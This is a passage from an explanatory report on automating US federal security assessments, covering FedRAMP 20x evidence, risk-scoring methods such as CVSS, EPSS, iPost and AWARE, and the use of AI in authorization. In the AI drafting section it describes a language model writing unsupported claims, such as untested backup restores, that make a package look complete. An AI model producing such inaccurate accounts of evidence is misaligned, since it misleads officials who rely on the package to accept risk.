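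The Department of Veterans Affairs was the first agency to submit a security plan in OSCAL, well before the deadline, according to MeriTalk. It is unclear how many others followed.

The requirements for cloud companies advanced more slowly. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that companies certified under its older process, known as Rev5, convert their packages to machine-readable form. Most commenters were deeply concerned about converting material they had maintained by hand for years, and nearly all wanted more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) scaled the plan back in March. Only services in the highest class would have to provide complete machine-readable data. The others could supply most of it as lightly structured text instead of Word and Excel files. For services that are already certified, both requirements begin with the first annual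 assessment after November 1, 2027.

FedRAMP also chose not to prescribe the structure of the files. It named the OSCAL Foundation, an industry group, as one partner that could supply templates, and it released its own data schemas in June 2026, according to its change history. An agency that met OMB's deadline may therefore have tools that read OSCAL but receive few OSCAL files from its older cloud suppliers.

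### FedRAMP 20x replaces the narratives

FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, is the main live trial of automated evidence. According to Teuscher, a company's security plan under the older process often ran to 800 or 1,000 pages, and an assessor checked it once a year. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

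Under FedRAMP 20x, companies report on Key Security Indicators instead of writing a narrative for each control. Each indicator is a short statement of a capability that a service must have. The 2025 pilot had seven indicators, divided into 51 items called validations. Later versions use the term "indicator" for each item, and AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 of them in 12 themes.

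Some of the pilot's validations are already close to being tests. One requires a company to configure all its resources to limit incoming and outgoing traffic. Software can list every resource on a cloud platform, read its traffic rules and flag any without limits. Another requires the company to design its systems to minimize the attack surface, the points where an intruder could try to get in. A program can count open ports, but people have to argue about whether the number is as low as it could reasonably be.

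The company's software collects the evidence, runs the checks and publishes the results on a dashboard and in a machine-readable file. As FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* describes, an independent assessor then validates the material and attests to its quality. FedRAMP then reviews the package.

FedRAMP aimed to automate validation of more than 80 percent of the requirements, or at least 41 of the pilot's 51 items. The choice of items makes that goal easier to reach. Teuscher notes that the controls related to the first indicators excluded three families that the older baseline for low-impact services draws on: maintenance, media protection, and physical and environmental protection. The omission is reasonable because 20x accepts only services that run on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified, where another company handles physical security. But an agency with its own data center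 could automate just as skillfully and reach a lower percentage.

The indicators also have to be matched to controls, because agencies still choose their controls from SP 800-53. FedRAMP therefore lists related controls beside each indicator. In October 2026 it added eight entries to the list for one indicator on training, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). A passing result on that indicator is evidence about all the related controls, but it doesn't establish that the company meets every one, and a tool that assumed it did would overstate what anyone had checked.

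### A report from inside the pilot

Teuscher led several submissions in the first phase of the pilot and had earlier worked for a company that sells compliance software. He reports that most evidence came from automated queries to the cloud platform and that the process needed only one or two full-time engineers. He found savings at nearly every step of the RMF, especially in assessment and authorization.

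The staffing figure is encouraging but hard to generalize from. Teuscher's team used AI tools and built on earlier audits, and the figure excludes the work on those audits and the time spent by the independent assessor and FedRAMP's reviewers. He doesn't report how many of the 51 validations his team automated, or how often an automated result was wrong. He was describing his own work, so he could see details that an outsider would miss, but his account may also be biased.

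He advises companies to reuse evidence from commercial audits such as SOC 2, a common review of a company's security controls, and says this worked well. But FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says no participants were interested in actively reusing existing assessments. Companies may have reused the underlying data and tools without asking FedRAMP to accept the earlier auditor's conclusions.

FedRAMP received 26 complete packages in that phase, which ran from April to September 2025, and finished reviewing 13 before the phase ended. It blamed unexpected demand for the unfinished reviews. It also had fewer people to review packages, as its staff had fallen from more than 80 to 28, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Unveils Next Phase of Modernization*. The quality of the packages ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP concluded that independent assessment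 would have to change entirely, because auditors were used to checking controls one by one against a minimum standard.

Makers of compliance software were the largest group of applicants to the pilot. They were probably better prepared than most to produce automated compliance evidence, so an ordinary software company may find the process harder than they did.

### Where the program stands in late 2026

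A second phase tested the approach at the moderate level and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP granted the first pilot authorizations in March 2026, and consolidated rules followed in June. By then FedRAMP had renamed its approval a "certification" and replaced the low, moderate and high labels with classes. It opened 20x applications for Class A on August 3 and for Classes B and C on August 31 (FedRAMP, 2026).

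| Class | Intended use | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Companies entering the federal market, which share a small amount of information | 7 |
| B | Light or small-scale use, close to the old low level | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Services that a whole agency may use, close to the old moderate level | 1 under the full rules, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | Services whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives, close to the old high level | None |

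According to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, the first company to earn Class C under the full rules was Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and nearly 100 other products had begun the process. According to the same article, FedRAMP's marketplace listed 557 certified services in November, and 37 of them, about 7 percent, held a 20x certification. FedRAMP had by then published draft requirements for a Class D pilot, and it plans to offer that class formally in early 2027.

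Each class sets how much information a company must share and how much it must report afterward. According to FedRAMP's explanation of its rules, the class letters are unrelated to how secure a service is. A certification is not an ATO, and the risk of using the service stays with the agency. A company can now apply for a 20x certification without an agency sponsor, which reduces its search for a willing official, but each agency that wants to use the service still needs its own official to sign.

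FedRAMP said in its recap of the first phase that the indicators improved "confidence and overall security", but it gave no measurement of either, such as the number of weaknesses that the automated checks found and the old assessments had missed. FedRAMP also said in November that government use of the pilot products was already widespread, but that it lacked the data to show this properly.

The older process is a weak standard of comparison. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, found that FedRAMP had approved a large Microsoft product even though its reviewers complained of inadequate security documentation and couldn't vouch for the product's security. Live data could make such gaps harder to hide, but someone would still have to refuse to approve the product.

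Agencies must also use the data they receive. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office urged three agencies to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*, 2026). One was the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had been the first agency to submit a plan in OSCAL.

### What resists automated testing

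A program can confirm that a security policy exists and that a senior official signed it within the past year, but it is much harder to check automatically whether the policy is sensible or whether anyone follows it. Training is similarly hard to assess. FedRAMP's training indicator requires a company to keep reviewing how effective its training is, but the data that software can most easily collect shows who finished the course. Simulated phishing messages measure effectiveness more directly, though they cover only one of the mistakes that employees can make.

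Badge readers and door sensors produce plenty of data about a building, but if an employee holds the door for a stranger, the log shows only one authorized entry. Software can check a recovery plan's date, approvals and required headings. A drill in which staff restore the benefits website from its backups would show whether the backups work and how many hours the job takes. A knowledgeable reader, or perhaps a language model if its judgment proves good enough, can assess whether the plan prepares for the right emergencies.

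Some requirements that look like paperwork can be tested. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to reach cloud companies about an emergency directive, but its messages systematically failed to get through because the companies had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now sends test messages every quarter, and companies must receive and act on its communications to keep their certification (FedRAMP, 2026). A reply shows that someone at the company is reading the messages, not just that the company once listed an address on a form.

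A company that checks the date on its recovery plan and a company that restores its backups every month could both count the same requirement as automated, so an automation percentage can hide the difference between them. An agency should therefore find out what each check tests and keep human assessors for what it leaves out.

### Coverage, freshness, provenance and integrity

Even a well-designed test can mislead if its evidence is poor. *Freshness* is the age of the evidence compared with how quickly the system changes. According to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, FedRAMP's documentation calls for automated validation at least every seven days for low-impact systems and every three days for moderate-impact ones. Resources that are not machines must be validated at least every three months. On the three-day schedule, a forgotten account could stay open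 for almost three days before a check noticed it. The record needs both the time when the tool collected the data and the time when it ran the test. Otherwise, if the nightly program kept rereading an account list from January, each result would show the date of the latest test and hide the age of the list.

*Provenance* means which tool produced the evidence, which version of the test was used, and who controlled the tool. Without that information, an official can't tell whether the evidence meets NIST's independence rule for moderate- and high-impact systems. Under 20x, an independent assessor examines the company's evidence, but this review helps only if the assessor looks at how the tests work as well as at their output.

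*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the evidence since the tool recorded it. A digital signature can reveal later changes, and Bright Defense reports that 20x companies must include the independent validation results unmodified. But a signature doesn't show that the results were correct in the first place. If the scanner lacked permission to see half the accounts, its report would be misleading even with a valid signature.

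*Coverage* is the share of the system that the evidence describes, and poor coverage can make a dashboard look better. Suppose the inventory for the benefits website lists 50 servers, each with a small program that checks for unused accounts and reports every night. The program has stopped working on 10 servers, and the other 40 all report and pass. A team then scans the network and finds five more servers that were missing from the inventory.

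| What the dashboard divides by | Servers known to pass | Total | Figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that reported | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Servers in the inventory | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Servers in the inventory or found by the scan | 40 | 55 | 73% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Without data from the other 15 servers, the official can know only that between 73 and 100 percent of all the servers meet the rule. The official can't safely assume that the missing servers resemble the rest, because a reporting program may stop when a server is badly maintained or when an intruder switches the program off, and either makes other problems on that server more likely. If failing servers stopped reporting, the dashboard's figure could rise even as the system got worse.

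IR 8011 treats missing data as a defect. Its volume on hardware includes checks for devices that don't report, low completeness and late data, all measured against an inventory. The inventory also needs to be checked, for example with a network scan, because these checks can't detect missing data from a server that isn't listed.

An OSCAL finding has only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, with room for a reason, so the file format does not settle how to count servers that returned no data. Whoever builds the tool must decide that before anyone combines the results into a score. If the calculation leaves those servers out and all the others pass, the official sees 100 percent and has no reason to ask about them.

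## How can that evidence be turned into a risk score?

An official who accepts residual risk needs to know how much harm a system could cause and how likely that harm is. The nightly check on the benefits website can show that former employees' accounts are still open, but it can't show what an intruder could do with those accounts or whether an intruder will try to use them.

NIST defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens an organization. It typically depends on the harm the event would do and its likelihood. SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessments, covers threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. Multiplying an event's probability by its cost gives its expected loss.

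A count of failed controls leaves out both. Suppose the team closes the website's old accounts but has not yet replaced the file library and lets three policy documents pass their review dates. The number of failures rises from two to four, although the site is almost certainly safer. The count also depends on how the assessor divides the controls, since one neglected account can cause failures on more than one determination statement.

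### Public data on software flaws

Much of the data used to calculate a risk score comes from public information about known flaws. Most published flaws receive an identifier on a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). If a researcher publishes a flaw in the website's file library, a tool can use the flaw's CVE identifier to look up several measures.

The best-known method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades severity from 0 to 10. The industry body FIRST maintains it, and the current version is 4.0. Its base metrics describe the flaw itself, including how an attacker reaches it and how much damage a successful attack does. Threat metrics cover conditions that change, such as whether working attack code exists, and environmental metrics cover where the software runs. If nobody fills in those two groups, the calculation assumes the worst,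 according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

A base score is therefore the same for a public website as for a test machine in a locked room. Opening every upload in an isolated environment, as the official required for the file library, could greatly reduce the risk but would leave the base score unchanged. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) labels a score from base metrics alone CVSS-B, adding T only if threat data were used and E only if environmental data were used. A tool that displays the score should also display this label, so that users can see what the score leaves out.

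Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE a probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. A statistical model estimates this probability from features of the flaw, and its developers train it on attacks that security companies have detected on their customers' networks. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version had 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet, while the second had more than 1,000.

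Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which builds the model and sells services around it, tested how well it ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones. Version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4, according to the company's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Despite the company's commercial interest, its argument for using EPSS is still good. An agency that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have to fix over half of all published flaws, and attackers use only a small fraction of them.

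An EPSS score of 0.10 means a 10 percent chance that someone, somewhere in the world, will try to exploit the flaw, successfully or not. It is not the chance that the benefits website will be breached. The score can also be too low for a flaw that attackers have already used. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that the model's designers deliberately left past exploitation out of its inputs. When they tried including it, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, and its predictions got worse.

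Agencies can identify flaws that attackers have already exploited by checking the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, maintained by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. The catalog includes a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, affects technology that the government or critical infrastructure uses, and has a remedy such as a patch or workaround. In December 2024 the catalog held 1,228 entries, about 0.5 percent of all CVEs, while research cited by Mell and Spring found evidence of exploitation for about 5 percent. The catalog's narrower scope explains part of the difference, but a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence of safety.

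### Estimating which flaws attackers have already used

Mell worked at NIST and Spring at CISA, and they proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to estimate what the catalog misses. The calculation takes a flaw's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day period since publication. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the chance that nobody saw an attack in that period. Multiplying those chances together gives the probability of no observed attack in the whole time, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability of at least one:

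LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the EPSS scores, and the last one is scaled down if its period is incomplete. The result is a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. In one of the paper's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16 in the 20 periods examined, but its LEV probability was 0.70.

Small errors in each period's probability also accumulate. Twenty periods at 5 percent give a LEV probability of 64 percent, while twenty at 4 percent give 56 percent. Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it isn't public. When they compared LEV with CISA's catalog, the flaws with a LEV probability above 0.1 included no more than 60 percent of the catalog's entries. They conclude that LEV can supplement the catalog but not replace it.

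They also suggest a composite score, which is the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, its LEV probability and, if the flaw is in the catalog, 1. This is a sensible way to choose what to patch first. Multiplying the result by the cost of a breach would be a mistake, because a 1 means that somebody has attacked a system somewhere, and the website's chance of a breach could be far lower.

All these measures depend on the CVE list, which has gaps. In October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that vendors or researchers had used in public but that had no record on the list. More importantly, a former employee's open account will never have a CVE identifier because it is not a flaw in a product. Anyone who wants a single score for the website has to choose a number for the account.

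### What iPost rewarded at the State Department

The State Department made such choices for tens of thousands of Windows computers. Its iPost program gave each computer points for every weakness, with more points meaning more risk. A site's score was the average number of points per computer, so that large and small embassies could be compared fairly. Each site received a letter grade from A to F.

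The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, set out the points in *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application* (2011). These are six of the ten components.

| Weakness | Points in August 2010 |
|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | Up to 10 each |
| Missing patch | 3, 6, 9 or 10, depending on severity |
| Outdated antivirus file | 6 per day after a six-day grace period |
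| User password more than 60 days old | 1 per day, or a fixed 200 if the date of the last change was missing |
| Computer not reporting properly to management software | 100 plus 10 per day, after a grace period |
| Computer not scanned for vulnerabilities in 15 days | 5, plus 1 for every further 7 days |

An account with no recorded password change received as many points as twenty of the most severe vulnerabilities. Staff from two bureaus had agreed on the score ranges through discussion, and GAO found no record of how far they had considered threats, impact or likelihood. State officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered these factors. To score vulnerabilities, the department used a formula to widen the gap between high and low CVSS base scores, but it did not adjust the scores for its own network.

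The last row created a perverse incentive to miss scans. Suppose a computer has three vulnerabilities worth 10 points each. If the scanner stops reaching it and the old results expire, a 5-point penalty replaces the 30 points. The penalty would take another 25 weeks to reach 30. GAO found that missed scans were common but did not report that anyone avoided scans on purpose.

Despite its arbitrary points, iPost got people to fix things. Of 40 officials GAO surveyed, 31 looked at it at least once a week, and more than half found the numerical scores very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first. Sites graded C− or below for three months in a row were supposed to receive a warning letter, and 62 of 483 sites received one in a year. According to Route Fifty (2009), John Streufert, then the department's chief information security officer, said high-risk vulnerabilities had fallen by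 90 percent in a year and the cost of certifying systems by 62 percent. Streufert was describing his own program, and it rewarded staff for removing vulnerabilities, but GAO agreed that iPost had improved the department's security.

The auditors mainly criticized the score for covering only part of the risk. It left out routers, firewalls, databases and every computer that did not run Windows. It also left out physical security, recovery planning and personnel security, because the designers had started with whatever their existing tools could measure. The department's chief financial officer, James Millette, replied that covering every area was "impossible and impracticable", according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). His defense is reasonable for a tool used by administrators of Windows computers, but an authorizing official also accepts the risk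 from everything the score left out.

GAO also warned that a site's score could fall even if its risk did not. The department curved scores for fairness, moved points to another office when local staff couldn't fix a problem, and transferred responsibility for some overseas computers to domestic units. It also did not use iPost results to update the network's security plan, assessment report or plan of action and milestones. The official who had to accept the risk could therefore have read the whole authorization package without learning about the problems found in daily scoring.

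Twelve years later, GAO found that the department's systems were still vulnerable and attributed many of the deficiencies to its IT structure and an insulated culture, problems that a score for Windows computers could not have been expected to fix.

### AWARE and the federal dashboard

CISA extended the idea across the civilian government. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program gives agencies monitoring tools and a shared dashboard, and it built a score called Agency-Wide Adaptive Risk Enumeration (AWARE) partly from iPost and partly from a Justice Department system. CISA's *CDM Program AWARE Scoring Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the formula as a product of four factors:

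AWARE score = scaled base CVSS × age × weight × tolerance

The first factor is the CVSS base score, which CISA puts on a logarithmic scale to give priority to the worst flaws. The age factor doubles a flaw's score 90 days after the flaw is published. The weight rises if CISA has intelligence that attackers are using the flaw, and also if the computer belongs to a high-impact system. Tolerance is a grace period that keeps a new flaw out of the agency's federal score while staff test and install the patch.

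AWARE scores two defects besides software vulnerabilities. One is a failed check of a security setting, which receives a value on the CVSS scale. The other is unauthorized hardware, meaning a device with no assigned owner on the dashboard.

The formula rewards agencies for patching promptly and knowing who owns their equipment, both worthwhile. But assigning a device to an owner removes the hardware defect even if the device is insecure. Newly published flaws count least, although attackers may exploit them within days, so the formula relies heavily on CISA raising the threat weight in time. The benefits website has a moderate rating and would get no extra weight for the sensitivity of its records. The formula has no separate factor for whether a machine is reachable from the internet. AWARE also doesn't measure recovery plans, training or whether staff would notice an intruder.

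AWARE multiplies threat by impact, so its formula resembles NIST's definition of risk more than iPost's sum does. But none of its factors is a probability or an amount of harm, so a score of 600 doesn't correspond to any particular chance or loss.

When 35 agencies had AWARE scores, MeriTalk reported that Kevin Cox, who then managed the program, had called the first version a "blunt instrument" that later versions would refine. CISA used AWARE to measure an agency's overall position and intended to develop scores for individual systems later, according to *Agency-Wide Adaptive Risk Enumeration (AWARE)*, a page CISA has since marked as archived. As described there, AWARE could help a department compare itself with others but not help an official decide about one website.

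### A hundred small findings and one large one

iPost and the total AWARE score are kinds of weighted sum: give each finding a number and add the numbers up. An invented example shows how badly that can go wrong. System A has 100 findings with a score of 4, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss over the next year. System B has one finding with a score of 10 and a 30 percent chance of causing a $5 million loss.

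| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 400 | 10 |
| Average score | 4 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 100 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $5,000 | 0.30 × $5,000,000 = $1,500,000 |

By the sum, A is 40 times as bad as B. By expected loss, B is 300 times as bad as A.

The average ranks the systems correctly, but only because B has no minor findings. If B's assessor adds 99 trivial findings with a score of 1, the average drops to 1.09 and B appears safer than A, although nobody has fixed anything. The highest single score would still be 10. A tool should at least display that score beside the total, though it would be the same for a system with one finding scored 10 as for a system with fifty.

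Better weights could fix the sum in principle. But each finding in A has an expected loss of $50, so B's finding would need 30,000 times as many points, and a scale from 0 to 10 can't fit that difference. Anyone who could work out the right weight would already have estimated the losses and wouldn't need the points.

### Estimating the loss directly

In Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method published by the standards body The Open Group, an analyst describes a specific loss event, such as a thief copying applicants' income records, and estimates how often it will happen and what it will cost. The frequency is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the share that succeed. The cost includes direct losses, such as the staff time to respond, and secondary losses from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits.

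In the file library example, with invented figures, attackers upload 20 malicious files a year and 1 percent of them work. That means 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If each costs $2 million, the expected loss is $400,000 a year, or $200,000 over the six months the team needs to replace the library. If the isolated environment stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, the expected loss over those six months falls to $20,000. Unlike a CVSS score or a letter grade, these estimates let the official compare the value of requiring the isolated environment with its cost, and the remaining risk with the harm of taking the site offline.

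In practice, analysts enter ranges instead of single values. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the loss for one imaginary year and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a curve that shows, for example, a 10 percent chance of losing more than $1 million.

The inputs are the weak point. EPSS can't supply the 1 percent success rate, and few agencies have suffered enough similar attacks to estimate it from their own records. Analysts often have to rely on expert judgment, and running the simulation ten thousand times won't correct a bad guess. Dollars also measure some harms poorly. An applicant whose payment arrives three weeks late may lose a home, and that loss won't appear in the agency's accounts. An assessment of the benefits website could report the number of people affected and the length of the delay alongside the dollars.

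### Trees that end in an action

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), users answer a short series of multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action rather than a numerical score. Someone has to choose the action for each combination in advance, but doesn't have to decide how many points to assign to a factor such as a server being publicly reachable.

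In June 2026 CISA made a tree of this kind compulsory for civilian agencies. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive on security updates, four questions determine how quickly an agency must deal with a flaw:

- Is the vulnerable machine or service publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control?

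CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, and the agency has to answer the first itself. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists the possible outcomes in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*: a fix at the next major upgrade, within 60 days, within 14 days or within 3 days. The most urgent outcome is a fix within 3 days plus an investigation of whether an attacker has already broken in. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, according to a law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

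An official can see which answer produced a deadline and what would change it. For instance, removing a system from the internet can change the deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. With a weighted sum, the official might learn only that the score had dropped from 412 to 397.

The questions in this tree don't cover what the system is for. If the benefits website and a page of cafeteria menus have the same flaw and the same exposure, they get the same deadline. An earlier CISA guide to SSVC was meant to account for the effect on the particular organization, but that requires a judgment about every system, which an agency with thousands of flaws may not have time to make. The open accounts never enter the tree because they have no CVE identifier.

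A tree that assesses one flaw at a time can also miss combinations. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* gives the example of one flaw in an exposed web server and another in the internal system that controls Windows logins. Neither is in CISA's catalog, and under the directive each could wait. An attacker who used the first to get in and the second to move further could take over the whole network. Securin sells a risk index that it recommends using alongside the tree, but the objection is sound, and it applies equally to weighted sums. A loss model can represent the combined attack if the analyst thinks to include it.

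I think a loss estimate is the most useful of the three for an authorization decision, because the official has to compare a risk with the cost of avoiding it. The tree is better for setting patch deadlines, where staff must make thousands of similar choices quickly. A weighted sum is the easiest to build from existing data and can help an administrator decide what to work on each day, but it is the worst basis for accepting a risk.

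### Objections to scoring, and some replies

The mathematical objection is that arithmetic on grades isn't meaningful. NIST describes CVSS as a qualitative measure of severity, and nothing in the scale makes a 10 two and a half times as bad as a 4. Suppose one computer has three findings with a score of 4 and another has a single 10. The totals are 12 and 10, so the first computer looks worse. If the designer cubes each score and divides by 100, the individual findings stay in the same order, but the totals become 1.92 and 10 and the second computer looks worse. The choice of scale can therefore change which system ranks as riskier, even when the evidence is the same. The State Department and CISA both rescaled CVSS before combining it with anything else.

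An imperfect risk score is better than none for deciding what to fix first. GAO's survey supports this, since administrators who had lacked any such tool found the scores useful. But a score doesn't help an official decide whether a total of 400 is acceptable, because the total doesn't measure an amount of anything.

Averages can also hide a serious vulnerability on a single machine. On a site with 500 computers, a vulnerability worth 10 points added 0.02 to the iPost average, even if it was on the machine that held the most sensitive records. The department divided by the number of computers to avoid penalizing large sites for their size. A tool can keep the average for comparing sites and list the worst findings separately, so that the official sees them whatever the average is.

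People also change their behavior when a score affects their grade. In the invented example, if each team fixed half its findings, A's would remove 200 points and reduce its expected loss by $2,500, while B's would remove 10 points and reduce its expected loss by $1.5 million. A manager who rewards point reductions will praise the wrong team, even if no one cheats. Teams can also cheat, for example by reclassifying a finding or moving a bad server to another office's inventory.

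The usual answer is that every performance measure invites some gaming, and that the pressure to lower a score also produces real repairs, as it did at the State Department. If the tool keeps the original findings and a history of every exception, reclassification and change in the formula, someone can check whether a lower score came from a repair. Even a ranking that no one has manipulated may not lead to a fix. Tenable, a security company, cites a Verizon report in which organizations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws from CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before.

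### Reporting a probability that nobody knows

Loss estimates can be criticized for a different reason, false precision. System B's expected loss of $1.5 million depends on a 30 percent probability that someone had to estimate. Recalculating the loss with other probabilities shows how sensitive it is to that estimate.

| Chance of B's $5 million loss | B's expected loss | Compared with A's $5,000 |
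|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | Equal |
| 1% | $50,000 | 10 times |
| 5% | $250,000 | 50 times |
| 30% | $1,500,000 | 300 times |
| 50% | $2,500,000 | 500 times |

B is the greater risk at any probability above 0.1 percent, so an assessor who can't decide whether the probability is 5 or 50 percent can still confidently tell the official to deal with B first. The weighted sum produced a precise but incorrect ranking.

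The official may also have to decide whether B's risk is acceptable at all, and then the range matters more. Suppose the agency would tolerate an expected loss of up to $1 million on this system. The risk is within that limit only if the probability is no higher than 20 percent, so a range of 5 to 50 percent leaves the question open. The report should give the range of expected loss, from $250,000 to $2.5 million, and not just the best estimate of $1.5 million. It should also give the evidence for that estimate and point out that the answer changes at 20 percent. The official would then know that a penetration test might settle the matter, and could order one before signing.

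An expected loss also doesn't show how large the actual loss could be. B's expected loss from this finding is $1.5 million, but it will lose either $5 million or nothing. An office that couldn't survive a $5 million loss might refuse the risk even if the chance were only 5 percent. A's expected loss is $5,000 whether or not its findings are connected, but the size of the likely loss differs. If the findings are independent, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one causes a loss, and the total would then most likely be $50,000. If all 100 servers share an administrator's password and one theft would open every one of them, A has a 0.1 percent chance of losing $5 million at once.

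## What can language models and AI agents add to an assessment?

The loss estimate for the benefits website depended on how often a malicious upload would succeed, and no public database includes that figure. Other evidence about the site, such as its access policy and recovery plan, is written in prose, which rule-based tests can hardly use. A language model can read and write prose. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools over several steps, can also search databases or probe a running system. Together, they could help with four parts of an assessment.

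| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting package text | System records, design notes, earlier packages | A security plan or report in the required format | A sentence matches no record, which nobody sees until someone compares the two |
| Judging whether written evidence satisfies a control | The control's text and the agency's documents or test results | A verdict with reasons | A careful assessor reaches a different verdict from the same evidence |
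| Linking weaknesses to threats and system design | A list of components, known flaws, threat reports | Likely attack paths and places to watch | A path runs through a machine that doesn't exist, or an attack takes a path that isn't listed |
| Testing a running system by simulated attack | A defined target, permission to attack it, attack tools | A record of what the agent broke into and how | Staff can't repeat the break-in, or a real intruder later uses a route the agent missed |

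### Drafting, and the gaps that good prose covers

Some teams already use AI to draft descriptions of how a system meets each control, using information from project records, according to a practitioner whom Carroll cites. Carroll would go further and have a central tool fill in standard forms from data about the system's design. Carroll advises against letting officials keep their different templates and using AI to translate between them. Translation becomes less accurate as the templates diverge, and it adds risk where requirements are ambiguous or conflict.

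Suppose the website's team has never restored the site from its backups. An engineer filling in the security plan by hand might leave that entry blank or write something vague, and the assessor would ask about it. A language model can easily write that the team restores the site every quarter and records the results, because many security plans contain a sentence like that. The claim reads as well as the sentences around it, so nothing on the page shows that the evidence is missing. A model can make almost any package "look right", and officials already tend to pass packages that do.

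The best protection is to require every finding to cite the specific file, log or test result it rests on, with its date and version. Software can then flag any statement without a citation, and a reviewer can open the source instead of judging the prose. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, also argues that a correct final answer isn't enough unless people can inspect the evidence behind it.

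*AspisAI* (2026), a proposal for checking evidence against several standards at once, gives an example in which the evidence was an approved access control policy, a report on multifactor login settings and a sample of access logs. Coverage was only 85 percent because an upgrade to one database was still pending. The finding identified the property that fell short and the clause that required it, so the team would know what to fix and an auditor could trace the finding back to its source.

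A citation to a real, relevant document can still fail to support the claim. If the benefits website's plan cites the backup policy as proof that restoration works, the file shows only that somebody wrote a policy. Someone has to check whether the cited document supports the claim, at least for a sample of findings and for every finding where an error would have serious consequences.

### Five minutes instead of a week

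The Army has tried using AI to judge a real system's test results. Its tool, AI Flow, reads a system's RMF test results and produces a profile of how far the system meets the Department of War's zero trust requirements. Under zero trust, every user and device must prove its identity and permissions before reaching any data, even from inside the network. The department wants to reach a target level of zero trust by fiscal year 2027.

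*Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes a team that first spent five months matching 91 zero trust activities to the thousands of small, testable statements into which the Army divides its controls. This preparation took much longer than the AI's work. The tool, AI Flow, has two agents. One checks whether a system complies, and if it falls short, the other identifies the gaps and gives guidance that refers to the relevant policies and required documents.

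The pilot covered one system, the Army Food Management Information System. AI Flow finished its review in about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert, and the Army reported that it was 89 percent accurate. Hochenberg doesn't say what counted as the right answer or how many judgments the figure covers. Accuracy was most likely measured against a human expert's review of the same results. In that case, AI Flow agreed with the expert 89 percent of the time, and some of the disagreements could be the expert's mistakes.

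AI Flow's 89 percent accuracy doesn't show how serious its errors were. If it made one judgment for each of the 91 activities, about 10 were wrong. At the same rate, 300 judgments would include about 33 errors. All 33 could be complaints about paperwork that was complete, which would waste some staff time, or one of them could be a pass for a system whose administrators log in with only a password.

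Errors also reduce the time saved. Nobody knows in advance which 33 judgments are wrong, so a reviewer who wants to find them all must check all 300. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, longer than the expert's working week. If every judgment cites its evidence and the reviewer needs only two minutes for each, the check takes 10 hours. These checking times are invented, but the Army's comparison of five minutes with a week doesn't include any checking.

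### Studies with a published answer key

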